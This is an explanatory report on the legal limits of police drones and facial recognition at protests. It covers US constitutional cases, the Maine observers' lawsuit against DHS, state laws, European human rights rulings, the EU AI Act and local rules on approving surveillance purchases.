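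The arguments about face searches are more evenly balanced. A face search has several features that worried the justices about phone records. It works backwards in time, costs police almost nothing, and can cover everyone in the picture, including people nobody suspects of anything. But the Court wrote in 1973 that nobody can reasonably expect that "his face will be a mystery to the world". Searching a single picture also gives police a name rather than a history of someone's movements.

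Whether police need a warrant may depend on how they use face recognition software. Comparing a still of a man throwing a bottle with custody photographs looks like a faster version of showing the picture around the station, and courts would probably allow it without a warrant. Naming everybody in the footage of a march, or following one face through months of video from many cameras, is much closer to the phone-location tracking that required a warrant in *Carpenter*.

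The Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Texas* (1979) that officers can't stop people and make them identify themselves without reasonable suspicion of a crime. With a face-scanning phone app such as Mobile Fortify, an agent can learn a marcher's name without stopping or asking her. The Court hasn't decided whether the 1979 rule applies to these scans, and the government can argue that taking a photograph in public is not a stop.

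### Why fear of being watched isn't enough

The First Amendment seems a more natural basis for a demonstrator's claim, but courts hear only plaintiffs with "standing", which means an actual or imminent injury. After the riots of 1967, the US Army gathered information on civilian political activity, including lawful meetings. Activists sued, saying the programme discouraged them from speaking. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled against them five to four because they had not shown "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm".

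*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) made that requirement harder to meet. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law on foreign surveillance, and some had paid to travel abroad rather than discuss sensitive matters by phone. The Court held, again by five to four, that they couldn't show that interception was "certainly impending". It also held that money spent to avoid a danger that might never arrive didn't count as an injury.

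These cases make it very hard for someone who stays home because of a police drone to sue. The rule blocks lawsuits that rest only on a claimed chilling effect, but it also protects secret programmes from legal challenge, because people can rarely prove that one has affected them.

A claim of retaliation has a better chance, because it concerns something officials did to a particular person. The plaintiff has to show that:

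- she was doing something the First Amendment protects
- officials then did something that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing
- her protected activity was a substantial reason for it

Officials can still win by proving that they would have acted in the same way anyway.

A Minnesota observer lost her airport privileges three days after an agent addressed her by name. That is the kind of concrete harm the Laird plaintiffs lacked, but she would still have to prove that she lost the privileges because she was observing. Motive is harder to prove if agents scan everyone in a street than if they scan only the people filming them.

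Filming police officers is protected in much of the country, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. The federal appeals court for most of New England called it "a basic, vital, and well-established liberty" in 2011. Officers there can restrict it only if they can reasonably conclude that the filming itself is interfering with their work, or is about to.

### Two observers in Maine

*Hilton v. Noem* is the main test so far of how these rules apply to agents who photograph their critics. The case became *Hilton v. Mullin* when Markwayne Mullin replaced Kristi Noem as homeland security secretary. The plaintiffs were observing immigration arrests, but a demonstrator photographed in the same way would face the same legal obstacles.

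The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) describes two encounters, both confirmed by videos. On 21 January 2026, Elinor Hilton was recording an arrest in a Home Depot car park in South Portland when two agents filmed her with their phones, one from about six inches away. An agent told her that if she kept coming to "things like this" she would be on a domestic terrorist watchlist, and that agents would come to her house that night. Two days later, Colleen Fagan was filming agents nearby when one appeared to film her face and another her number plate. When she asked why, an agent replied with a remark about a "nice little database" that later spread online.

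The two women sued DHS and several of its agencies on 23 February. *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026), a page by Protect Democracy, which represents them, describes four First Amendment claims. Two are on behalf of a proposed class and allege that collecting and keeping observers' personal information is retaliation, and that it discourages free speech without serving a compelling government interest. The other two make similar arguments about the threats, for the named plaintiffs only.

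The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hilton v. Noem* quotes the class definition, which covers people who peacefully observe or record immigration enforcement in Maine and whose data the government collects for that reason. The class would not include someone photographed at an ordinary march.

The plaintiffs also asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that applies until the judge can consider the case more fully. The government replied that the agents had made "empty threats" that violated DHS policy. It said that neither woman's information had gone into a database, and that supervisors had reminded agents in Maine of the rules.

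### Why the judge refused

Judge John Woodcock denied the order on 23 March. He found that the plaintiffs had not proved that a database of observers existed, or that they were in it. He also noted that the government had worded its denial carefully, with its lawyers saying that these two plaintiffs weren't in such a database but never that none existed.

The plaintiffs also had little evidence about the technology. They conceded that they didn't know whether the agents had used personal or government phones, and they didn't know whether anyone had run their details through Mobile Fortify or Mobile Companion, an app for reading number plates. Agents' phones still held some of the pictures, partly because the lawsuit required the government to preserve them.

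They also hadn't proved an unofficial policy of intimidating observers. The judge called the two women's accounts detailed and credible, but two weren't enough to show a widespread practice. He contrasted the case with *Los Angeles Press Club v. Noem* (2025), in which journalists, legal observers and protesters accused DHS agents of using excessive force against them. The judge in that case had nearly 50 declarations (signed statements), which he called an "avalanche of evidence". He also relied on Noem's public statements endorsing the conduct. He granted a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the end of the case, even though DHS had written policies limiting such force.

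The comparison is fair as a matter of evidence, but it shows why surveillance is harder to challenge than force. Someone hit by a pepper ball knows it happened and can photograph the bruise, while someone whose face an agent has scanned may not notice, and the proof is on the government's computers.

The plaintiffs also had to show that the same thing would probably happen to them again. Past mistreatment alone isn't enough to get an injunction. In a 1983 case, a man whom Los Angeles police had choked could not get one against chokeholds for that reason. Woodcock gave weight to the government's assurance that it had corrected its agents. The plaintiffs' lawyer told him that the plaintiffs had since passed up chances to observe, but had not put that into evidence.

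Finally, Woodcock objected to the order itself, because a general ban on retaliating against peaceful observers would not tell agents clearly what they could not do. Nobody had explained how agents would recognise the two plaintiffs in order to leave them alone, and the lawsuit itself objected to identifying people. He cited *Tincher v. Noem* (2026), in which a federal appeals court suspended an order protecting peaceful protesters in Minnesota. The appeals court treated that order as a "universal injunction", one that protects people who are not parties to the case. The Supreme Court had restricted such injunctions in 2025.

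None of this decided whether the agents had broken the law. Woodcock said that he wasn't condoning what the videos showed, and that the plaintiffs might still find evidence of a wider policy.

### What the plaintiffs say they found

The judge allowed both sides to collect documents and question witnesses before a fuller hearing. Carlyn Williams and her spouse, Polyxenia Pantos, joined the lawsuit in April. On 2 October, the four plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction.

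Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) alleges that an agent phoned Williams to warn that she could be placed on a domestic terrorism watchlist. The motion alleges that he then classified her in an investigative database, under a label redacted in the public version, and that border officers detained her and Pantos because of that record. If so, an agent's file led to a border stop, as earlier reports on the case had said was possible, and the detention would be the concrete injury that *Laird* requires.

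According to the motion, the same agent tried and failed to create a similar record for Hilton. If so, the government's March statement that Hilton wasn't in a database was accurate but gave the court a misleading picture of what agents were doing. The statement didn't cover Williams because she was not yet a plaintiff.

Other allegations concern whether the agents were acting alone. When one team reported what it was doing with observers, the operation's command centre allegedly replied "Take em home", which the plaintiffs interpret as approval for leading people to their own houses. According to the motion, a DHS witness testified that agents who do this are acting within the scope of their job. In June, an agent allegedly drove to the address on Hilton's driving licence and stopped outside while she followed. Three months earlier, the government had assured the judge that it had reminded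 agents of the rules.

These are one side's claims, and the government disputes the case. They are better evidence than the first complaint because the motion cites the government's own messages and sworn testimony, but they come from limited inquiries into two of the 24 teams that ICE sent to Maine. The public can check little of the detail. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Portland Press Herald fights for transparency in lawsuit challenging federal immigration surveillance* (2026) reports that many of the papers are sealed or heavily redacted, and that the newspaper asked the court on 23 October to open them.

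The new request is also much narrower, which addresses the objection to vagueness. It asks the court to have Williams's records archived and the label removed, and to bar adverse action based on data collected because of the plaintiffs' protected activity. It would also ban agents in Maine from threatening observers with a terrorist watchlist or leading them to their homes. The plaintiffs want the decision sent to agents there. As of late November, Protect Democracy listed no ruling on the motion, and the government had also asked the judge to dismiss the case.

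Anyone who sues to find out what an agency knows about a protest group may have to tell the agency more about the group. In the observers' case, the government sought information about their activities, and in August the plaintiffs argued that the First Amendment allowed them to withhold some of it. The government's exhibits in that dispute included a list of the participants in a chat, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and the judge handling it temporarily sealed the list.

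### The rule against keeping records on protesters

Two years after *Laird*, Congress partly filled the gap with the Privacy Act of 1974. The Act requires federal agencies to "maintain no record describing how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment" unless a statute expressly authorises the record, the person consents, or the record is "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". The DHS policy that the government showed Judge Woodcock repeats the rule almost word for word.

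The law covers more than written files. An appeals court held in 1980 that a videotape of employees complaining at a meeting could be a record the law covers, so footage of a march could be one too. A Mobile Fortify photograph, which DHS stores with the location where the agent took it, is a harder case. The agency could argue that a face and a location don't describe anybody's politics. Plaintiffs would answer that they do if the location was a square full of protesters.

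Most disputes concern the exception for law enforcement. Courts disagree about whether an agency can keep a record indefinitely because it was relevant when collected. In 2019, the federal appeals court for the western states said no and ordered the FBI to delete a memo about the editors of an anti-war website. The appeals court in Washington, DC, took the opposite view in 1996. If agents photographed a marcher during an investigation that found nothing, whether they could keep the photograph may depend on which court heard the case.

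The Act protects only US citizens and permanent residents, and it doesn't bind local police. Someone seeking damages must prove that the agency broke the law intentionally or wilfully, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that distress alone doesn't entitle them to damages. The four claims in *Hilton* don't rely on the Act.

### New York's rules for watching political groups

New York has the best-known limits on local police. In 1971 activists including the lawyer Barbara Handschu sued over the police department's infiltration of political organisations. A 1985 settlement produced the Handschu guidelines, which a federal court still supervises. The court loosened them in 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Following lawsuits over the surveillance of Muslims, a 2017 settlement added a civilian representative to the committee that reviews investigations.

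Under the 2003 version, officers looking for terrorism may attend any event open to the public, but they may not keep what they learn "unless it relates to potential unlawful or terrorist activity". Police could therefore send an officer to a vigil, but could not keep a list of attendees merely because they came.

The rules have been hard to enforce against police filming. In February 2007, the judge supervising the settlement found that police had broken the guidelines by routinely filming peaceful demonstrations, but he reversed that decision four months later. The guidelines also deal mainly with investigations of political activity, so they are a poor fit for drones that police use to manage crowds, at least until somebody uses the video to investigate the people in it.

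### State laws on drones and face searches

Some states have passed more direct rules. The table quotes their main terms.

| State | What police may not do | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | Use a drone to "gather or retain data on private citizens peacefully exercising their constitutional rights" of speech and assembly | Police may observe for public safety if they gather and keep no data |
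| Minnesota | Use a drone to "collect data on public protests or demonstrations" without a warrant or a listed exception | One exception covers public events with a "heightened risk to the safety of participants or bystanders" |
| Illinois | Use its permission for drones at parades and festivals to film a "political protest, march, demonstration, or other assembly" | Other exceptions, such as preventing imminent harm, still apply |
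| Washington | Use facial recognition to "create a record describing any individual's exercise of rights guaranteed by the First Amendment" | Police may still search for a suspect's face |
| Maine | Request a face search to investigate someone without probable cause that the person pictured committed a serious crime | Federal agencies are outside the law |

Vermont's law is the clearest for marchers because it addresses recording. A police commander can watch live video to see whether a street is blocked but can't save it for later face searches.

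Minnesota's exception is much wider, because police could find a heightened risk at almost any large march, particularly if counter-demonstrators had announced that they were coming. The law requires officers to record which exception they relied on, and it lets people sue a department that breaks the rules. It also bars drones with facial recognition unless a warrant allows it, however dangerous police think the march will be. That rule covers the drone's own equipment, so it is less clear whether police may run the saved video through separate software.

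Washington's law is worded much like the Privacy Act but applies to state and local agencies. The word "record" makes it hard to interpret. If police identify one man who smashed a window, they create a record of an alleged crime, but if they identify everybody standing around him, they create a list of people at a protest. An investigator could do both with the same video, and an outsider would need the search logs to know whether police had identified one person or the whole crowd.

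State laws have little effect on federal agents, because states generally can't control how the federal government does its work. Maine's law would have required a local detective with a video of Hilton in the car park to have probable cause of a serious crime before asking for a face search, and filming an arrest isn't a crime. The federal agents who filmed her there did not have to follow that rule.

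## What do European and international human rights law require?

Under European human rights law, police may record or scan demonstrators only if a clear law allows it, the purpose is legitimate and the intrusion is proportionate to it. People can challenge this surveillance in court without proving the kind of injury American courts require. They have won against Russia, South Wales Police and the Paris police, but lost against London's Metropolitan Police in April 2026. The European Union's AI Act also bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, but its rules for searching stored footage will not apply until December 2027.

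### The Convention's test

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom, and is separate from EU law. Article 8 protects private life, Article 10 freedom of expression and Article 11 peaceful assembly. A state that interferes with one of these rights has to show three things:

- The interference has a basis in law, and that law is public, clear enough for people to foresee how police may use it, and contains safeguards against arbitrary use.
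- It serves a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime or disorder.
- It is "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that it meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to the aim.

Governments seldom fail to show a legitimate aim under the European Convention on Human Rights, because preventing crime or disorder covers almost anything police do at a march. The surveillance cases mostly depend on whether the interference was lawful and necessary in a democratic society.

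Claimants can usually show an interference with private life easily. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights explained that storing data about a person's private life is an interference, whatever officials later do with the data. This applies even to data about public activities such as joining an anti-government demonstration, and the court gives extra protection to records of peaceful protest because they reveal political opinions. Watching a public place through a camera that records nothing is not in itself an interference.

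Silkie Carlo, director of Big Brother Watch, challenged London's facial recognition policy. She had stayed away from protests where police were using the cameras, according to Page (2026) in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*. The police accepted that she could sue. An American judge would probably have dismissed her case before considering whether the policy was lawful, because *Laird v. Tatum* stops people from suing over a chilling effect alone.

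To challenge a policy under European human rights law, people must be victims of it; disliking the policy is not enough. Since 1978, however, the European Court of Human Rights has let some people challenge secret surveillance without proof that they were watched. Being allowed to bring a case does not guarantee winning it, as Carlo's defeat shows.

### A cardboard figure in the Moscow metro

The European Court of Human Rights' main ruling on facial recognition and protest concerns Nikolay Glukhin, a lone demonstrator whom Moscow police arrested in 2019. He had protested with a cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Russian law allowed one person to demonstrate without notifying the authorities unless he used a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the figure was such an object because it had a prop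 to hold it up, and fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles (about €283).

The police started with only photographs and a video from a public Telegram channel, and identified him in less than two days. Their report did not explain how they did so. Russian law did not require them to record a face search or tell him about one, so he could not prove that they had run one.

The judges accepted that police had used the technology twice, first to identify him from the online pictures and then to find him in the metro. They inferred this from how quickly he was identified and from the government's failure to answer when they asked it directly. In the Maine case, by contrast, the two observers lost their first request partly because they couldn't prove that a database existed. The comparison is imperfect, since the American judge was deciding on an emergency order and the US government did answer him, but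 it shows how much can depend on which side has to explain gaps in the evidence.

On the first part of the test, the judges had "strong doubts" about Russian law, which allowed police to process biometric data in connection with any court proceedings, with no limit on the kinds of case or the people they could target. The judges didn't settle that question, because the use of facial recognition failed the third part anyway. They called the measures particularly intrusive and said that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification. But Glukhin's offence was minor and not criminal, and he had blocked nothing and hurt nobody.

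The court found violations of Articles 8 and 10 and awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. Russia had left the Convention system in September 2022, ten months before the judgment, so the ruling's practical effect is in the countries that remain. It covers both live and retrospective searches there, and police use retrospective searches more often.

The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in Glukhin v. Russia doesn't ban facial recognition at protests. The judges accepted that fighting crime depends on modern techniques and said they were deciding only whether the use in that case was justified. Using facial recognition to find a man who threw a bottle at an officer would be much easier to justify, if a clear law allowed it.

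### Cardiff and the question of who and where

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, seemed to have a weaker complaint than Glukhin because nobody arrested or stopped him. South Wales Police were using live facial recognition when he was on a shopping street in December 2017, and they used it again in March 2018 at a defence exhibition in the city's Motorpoint Arena. Liberty, the civil liberties group that supported his case, says he was at a protest on the second occasion. He was on no watchlist, and the software automatically deleted the templates of people who did not match, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

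He lost in 2019 and won on appeal in August 2020. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) treated even a scan that ends in deletion as an interference with private life, so the police had to justify it. They failed on three points:

- **Law.** Local policies left individual officers too much discretion over who went on the watchlist and where the cameras went.
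- **Data protection.** The force's impact assessment, which the law requires before such processing, was inadequate.
- **Equality.** The force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its legal duty to consider equality required.

Tomlinson (2020) describes *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales* as the first successful legal challenge to facial recognition technology. But Bridges lost on proportionality. The Court of Appeal agreed with the lower court that the likely benefits outweighed the negligible effect on him, and refused to multiply that effect by the number of other people scanned.

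That last step is open to question at a protest. If surveillance deters people from attending, the harm to each person may be tiny, but the harm to the march may be large because a thousand people may stay away. The appeal concerned private life, so the court did not need to consider this and made no ruling on freedom of assembly.

### London's policy and the promised statute

The ruling set out what British police had to fix, and the Metropolitan Police adopted a more detailed policy in September 2024. Carlo challenged the policy with Shaun Thompson, a Black community volunteer. Officers had stopped Thompson near London Bridge that February after the cameras matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

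On 21 April 2026, the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy in *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*, 25 days before the force first used the technology at a protest. The policy allows its use in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations such as major events, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be in a particular place. Police must also assess proportionality each time, including the risk of discouraging lawful protest, and the judges considered this a real safeguard.

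Most of the argument was about crime hotspots. Page explains that the force divides London into a grid of hexagons and scores each one on three years of crime data. The top 25% in each police area count as hotspots before any other condition applies, however low crime is there. The claimants said this left officers free to put cameras almost anywhere busy. The judges replied that the number of passers-by was not a criterion and that many busy places did not qualify.

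The case settles less about demonstrations than its result suggests, because the claimants did not challenge deployments at major events or in protective security operations, the categories that best fit a large march. They also did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the judges found the rules clear enough but did not decide whether scanning marchers is necessary. A challenge to the King's Cross deployment in May could raise that question directly. The judges declined to consider permanent cameras, calling the subject speculation, but the force has since announced them for the West End. Thompson said he intended to appeal.

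Britain still has no statute specifically on police facial recognition. Officers rely on their general powers, data protection and equality law, and policies like London's. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published on 4 November, the government said it intends to introduce such a statute, with a new independent oversight body. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) names the Police Reform Bill, which would cover England and Wales, as the legislation for this.

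Under the plan in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), independent testers would check the software for bias, ministers would issue a code of practice, and the new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that refused to comply. At present, people like Bridges and Thompson have to bring cases themselves.

The proposed limit on use looks weaker. Police could use the technology only when they "believe wanted people could be present in an area". With more than 17,000 names on a typical London watchlist, that is true of almost any busy place. The announcement doesn't mention demonstrations, so a large march would easily meet the condition unless the bill adds a rule for them.

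### Grounding the Paris police drones

In spring 2020, Paris police used drones to enforce the coronavirus lockdown. In its *Ordonnance du 18 mai 2020* (2020), the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ordered them to stop until they had either a proper legal basis or equipment that made it impossible to identify people.

The police tried the second option and kept filming demonstrations with software that blurred the people in the pictures. La Quadrature du Net, which had brought the first case with the Ligue des droits de l'homme, went back to court and asked for a penalty of €1,024 for each day the police failed to comply. A Paris judge refused in November 2020, and the Conseil d'État (2020) overruled that judge on 22 December.

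Blurring the images did not make the surveillance lawful, because the drone first had to capture a clear picture. That was already processing of personal data, and no legal text authorised it. The judges also said the government had not shown that it needed drones to keep the public safe. The BBC's *France bans use of drones to police protests in Paris* reported that the police had to stop "without delay" and that parliament was already debating a security bill that would allow police drones.

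The ban lasted a little over two years in practice. The Constitutional Council struck down parliament's first drone rules in May 2021 as too loose, but upheld part of a second law, of January 2022. The government then issued the implementing decree, and police flew drones over May Day marches in 2023.

Under the new rules, police may film a gathering only if it is likely to cause serious disorder. Vie publique's *Usage de drones par les forces de l'ordre* explains that the prefect, the state's local representative, must authorise drone flights in writing, with reasons, a stated purpose and a defined area. Each French department has a cap on the number of drones, and a prefect can renew an authorisation only if no other method would achieve the purpose. Police can't put facial recognition on the drone, and the Constitutional Council added that they can't run the footage through separate facial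 recognition software. Minnesota's ban on facial recognition covers only the drone's own equipment.

The French result is mixed for campaigners, who won a complete stop that was followed by a regulated return. A ruling that police lack a legal basis can prompt parliament to provide one. The Cardiff case had a similar outcome.

### What the EU AI Act bans

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies in the 27 member states but not in Britain. It sets specific rules for particular tools, so police can't justify a use simply by arguing that it is proportionate. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as amended in July 2026.

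The main rule bans police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible places. In plain terms, that is live facial recognition. There are three exceptions, and each applies only if the use is strictly necessary:

- searching for missing people or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
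- finding or identifying a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.

The list includes murder, rape, terrorism and armed robbery. It does not include criminal damage, public disorder or taking part in a banned march.

Suppose police in an EU city have good intelligence that a man plans to shoot people at the Saturday march. To look for him with live facial recognition, they would need to go through several steps:

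1. Check that their country has passed its own law allowing the exception. Without one, the ban is total.
2. Complete an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database.
3. Get permission from a judge or an independent authority, limited to the time, place and people that are strictly necessary. In an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours, but must stop and delete everything if the answer is no.
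4. Use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for.
5. Notify the national regulators, and take no action that harms anyone legally on the strength of the software's output alone.

Even then, the cameras would have to scan everyone who walked past. The Act restricts whom police may look for, and why. A watchlist as long as London's would be very hard to fit into these rules.

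### Later searches, predictions and national security

Whether the AI Act's ban on real-time biometric identification applies depends on when police run the search. The ban covers identification "without a significant delay", including short delays that police introduce to avoid the rule. Officers who film a march and search the footage that night are probably outside the ban. *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) examines this distinction and asks in its subtitle whether the ban is "much ado about nothing".

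Later searches face looser conditions. The European Commission's *Article 26* bars police from running them in an untargeted way, without a link to a criminal offence, a criminal case, a real threat of an offence or a specific missing person. Police need approval from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours, except when they are first trying to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to a crime. They could therefore search for the bottle-thrower but could not identify everyone around him.

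Police don't have to follow those conditions yet. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In the amending regulation, it attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Older systems may get longer, because the rules exempt models already on the market until their makers significantly change them, and the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make those models comply. Until the conditions apply, later searches depend on national law, the Convention and a 2016 EU directive that allows police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary.

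| Police activity | Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition in public | Banned, with three exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Retrospective search of march footage | Must have a link to an offence, a threat or a missing person | 2 December 2027 |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality | 2 February 2025 |
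| Building a gallery by scraping faces from the internet or street cameras | Banned if untargeted | 2 February 2025 |

The word "solely" limits the ban on prediction. The ban would prohibit a tool that scored a protester as dangerous from her personality and contacts alone, but not one that helped an officer assess someone already linked to a crime by verifiable facts. It also applies only to predictions about people, so it doesn't cover forecasts of where a protest will take place or whether it will turn violent.

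The July 2026 amendments added bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material but did not change the rules on police use of live facial recognition.

The Act's largest gap is that it doesn't apply to AI systems that authorities use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whichever body operates them. A police system that is also used for ordinary crime is still covered. But a government could buy a separate system for its security service, or for a police unit doing security work, and use it to watch protest movements. That surveillance would still have to comply with the Convention, which accepts national security as a legitimate aim for restricting rights but not as an exemption.

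### Hungary's ban on Pride

On 18 March 2025, six weeks after the EU's ban on live facial recognition took effect, Hungary's parliament banned gatherings that break the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to children. The law was aimed at Budapest Pride, the annual march for LGBT rights. It allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, and it set fines of up to 200,000 forints, about €500.

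Using live facial recognition against such a march would break the AI Act. Attending was a petty offence, which is not on the Act's list of serious crimes, and a peaceful parade is no imminent threat to anyone's life. Hungary's defence would be that its searches are not live, because police send photographs to a state institute for comparison. Critics answered that a fast enough comparison still counts as real-time. If Hungary is right, the Act's conditions for later searches would still rule out most of these searches, since a petty offence is not a crime. However, those conditions don't apply until December 2027.

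The answer is simpler under the Convention. Police would be using facial recognition to punish peaceful demonstrators for a non-criminal offence, as in Glukhin's case, and the Strasbourg court has already held that this is not necessary in a democratic society. But a ruling can take years, while a fine or a decision to stay at home takes effect at once. Glukhin applied to the court in January 2020 and won in July 2023.

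Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared the march a city event, which he said needed no police permission, but the police banned it anyway. On 28 June 2025, more than 100,000 people marched despite the law, making it the city's largest Pride up to then. Anger at the ban probably brought some of them out, so the high turnout doesn't rule out that the threat of face searches kept others away.

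In July the police said they would not take action against people who had attended. Prosecutors charged Karácsony in January 2026 with organising a banned assembly and asked for a fine. Police fined none of the marchers, so none had a penalty based on a face match to challenge in court.

### How much weight do UN standards carry?

Outside Europe, the closest equivalent of the Convention's test is Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty the United States has ratified. Article 21 allows restrictions on peaceful assembly only if they conform with the law and are necessary in a democratic society for aims such as public safety.

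General Comment 37, the Human Rights Committee's 2020 guidance on Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, is not binding, but courts and governments can cite it when they interpret the treaty. It covers anonymity, privacy and armed robots. It says police must never use fully autonomous weapons against an assembly if the weapons can kill without meaningful human control. The police's use of the robot in Dallas would not have broken that rule, because an officer steered it and set off the charge.

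Whether anyone can rely on the guidance depends on the country. France, Hungary and Russia let individuals complain to the Committee, though it cannot enforce its decisions. Britain and the United States don't allow such complaints. When the United States ratified the treaty in 1992, it declared that the main articles were not directly enforceable in its courts, so an American demonstrator could cite General Comment 37 in court but couldn't win a case based on it.

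The UN's model protocol for policing protests has even less legal force. Clément Voule, then the UN's independent expert on freedom of assembly, presented it to the Human Rights Council in 2024 after working with two UN agencies. It is written for police commanders and covers planning, communication with organisers, de-escalation and accountability afterwards. A police force can adopt it as policy, but no country has to.

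Such documents can still influence binding law. The judges in Glukhin's case quoted part of a 2020 report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights among their legal materials. The report advises authorities not to record people at assemblies as a general rule, and to use any recordings only to identify suspects in serious crimes. This advice is stricter than the judgment, but lawyers for other demonstrators can now cite both.

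## Who must approve the purchase, and do the conditions hold?

In most American cities, police can acquire a drone or a facial recognition licence without any elected official voting on it. California is stricter about drones and robots, and a couple of dozen cities have surveillance ordinances, which require police to get an elected body's approval before acquiring surveillance technology. These rules have produced public hearings and written limits, but they have done much less to stop police from going ahead without approval. San Francisco police bought their first drones nearly five months before the vote that state law required. They kept them and now fly drones more than ten times as often.

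### How equipment reaches the police

A council that sets the police budget doesn't necessarily control what the police use, because much of the equipment comes from somewhere else.

| Route | Example | Vote by local elected officials? |
|---|---|---|
| City budget | Chula Vista's drones, at $1.5 million a year | Yes |
| Federal grant | Seattle's robot dog | Yes, in Seattle |
| Gift from a police foundation | Los Angeles's robot dog | Yes, in Los Angeles |
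| Seized assets | New York's two robot dogs | No |
| Free trial | The tool Los Angeles police tried out on tweets in 2020 | Usually not, as there is nothing to pay |
| Another agency's system | The border agency's Predator over Minneapolis | No |

Officials can accept a gift with very little discussion. In July 2026 the San Francisco Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the city's police, accepted $3 million from a police foundation for its real-time investigation centre. According to the San Francisco Police Commission's *July 15, 2026 Regular Meeting* (2026), the gift was on the consent calendar, where members approve routine items together, along with the free use of a baseball stadium for a recruitment event. The vote was 6 to 0 and no member of the public spoke. In 2025 the commission had unanimously accepted nearly $9.4 million from the crypto company Ripple and the same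 foundation to expand the drone programme and add ten launch sites. Chris Larsen, a founder of Ripple, had given $250,000 to the campaign for the ballot measure that let police fly drones.

Free trials and borrowed systems are harder for a council to control, because there may be no purchase to vote on. In 2020, San Francisco police had access to a business district's live cameras during protests against police violence, according to an EFF investigation mentioned in Gazetteer SF's *SFPD quietly deployed drones at Outside Lands*. The police owned none of the cameras. Three activists sued under the city's surveillance ordinance and lost in the trial court in 2022, partly because police had already used the network once, at the 2019 Pride parade, before the ordinance's deadline for existing technology.

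### AB 481, from the list to the remedy

California's AB 481, in force since January 2022, closes most of these routes for the equipment it covers. Police need approval before they buy, borrow or lease the equipment, or seek money for it, including by asking for a gift. They also need approval to use equipment they already own for a new purpose.

California's AB 481 applies to "military equipment", which includes armoured vehicles, assault rifles and tear gas, but also any remotely piloted aircraft or ground vehicle. San Francisco police had to put two of their first drones, which cost about $1,300 each, through the same process as an armoured car. The law does not cover software, so a California police force can subscribe to a face-search service or a feed of social media posts without going through that process.

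Police start by writing a policy for each type of equipment. The policy must cover the quantity, cost, training, legal rules and, most importantly for demonstrators, what officers may use the equipment for. Police must post the draft online at least 30 days before the public hearing.

The elected body then votes on an ordinance in an open meeting. It can approve the equipment only if it finds that no reasonable alternative would achieve the same safety, that the policy will protect civil rights, and that any purchase is reasonably cost-effective. The law sets no standard of evidence for these findings. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2024), the ordinance that approved police drones, covers all of them in four short clauses and cites no studies. This justification is thin, given how little evidence the Berkeley reviewers found for such drones.

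After approval, police must publish an annual report on their use of the equipment, complaints received, audit findings, any breaches of the policy and total costs. They must hold a public meeting within 30 days of publishing it. The elected body reviews the ordinance every year and decides whether to renew it.

If the elected body decides that a type of equipment doesn't comply with the law, it must refuse to renew the approval or require changes to the policy. AB 481 provides no fines, and no state inspector checks compliance. A resident can ask a court to order police to comply, but that takes money and time. In practice, enforcement depends mostly on the politicians who approved the equipment.

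Still, the law has affected public hearings and votes. CalMatters attributes the heated drone hearings across California to the law and to privacy lawsuits. The law also played a part in San Francisco's 2022 votes on police robots. Supervisor Dean Preston's office noted in *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course* that the reversal came amid questions about whether the first vote had met the state's transparency requirements.

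### Berkeley's surveillance ordinance

Surveillance ordinances cover the software that AB 481 leaves out. Berkeley, California, adopted one of the stricter ones in 2018.

The Berkeley ordinance covers equipment and software that collect information about identifiable people or groups. City staff need the council's approval before they accept a grant or donation for such technology, acquire it with or without payment, use it in a new way, or agree to share it with an outside organization. A free trial or a formal agreement to use another agency's face-search system therefore needs a vote.

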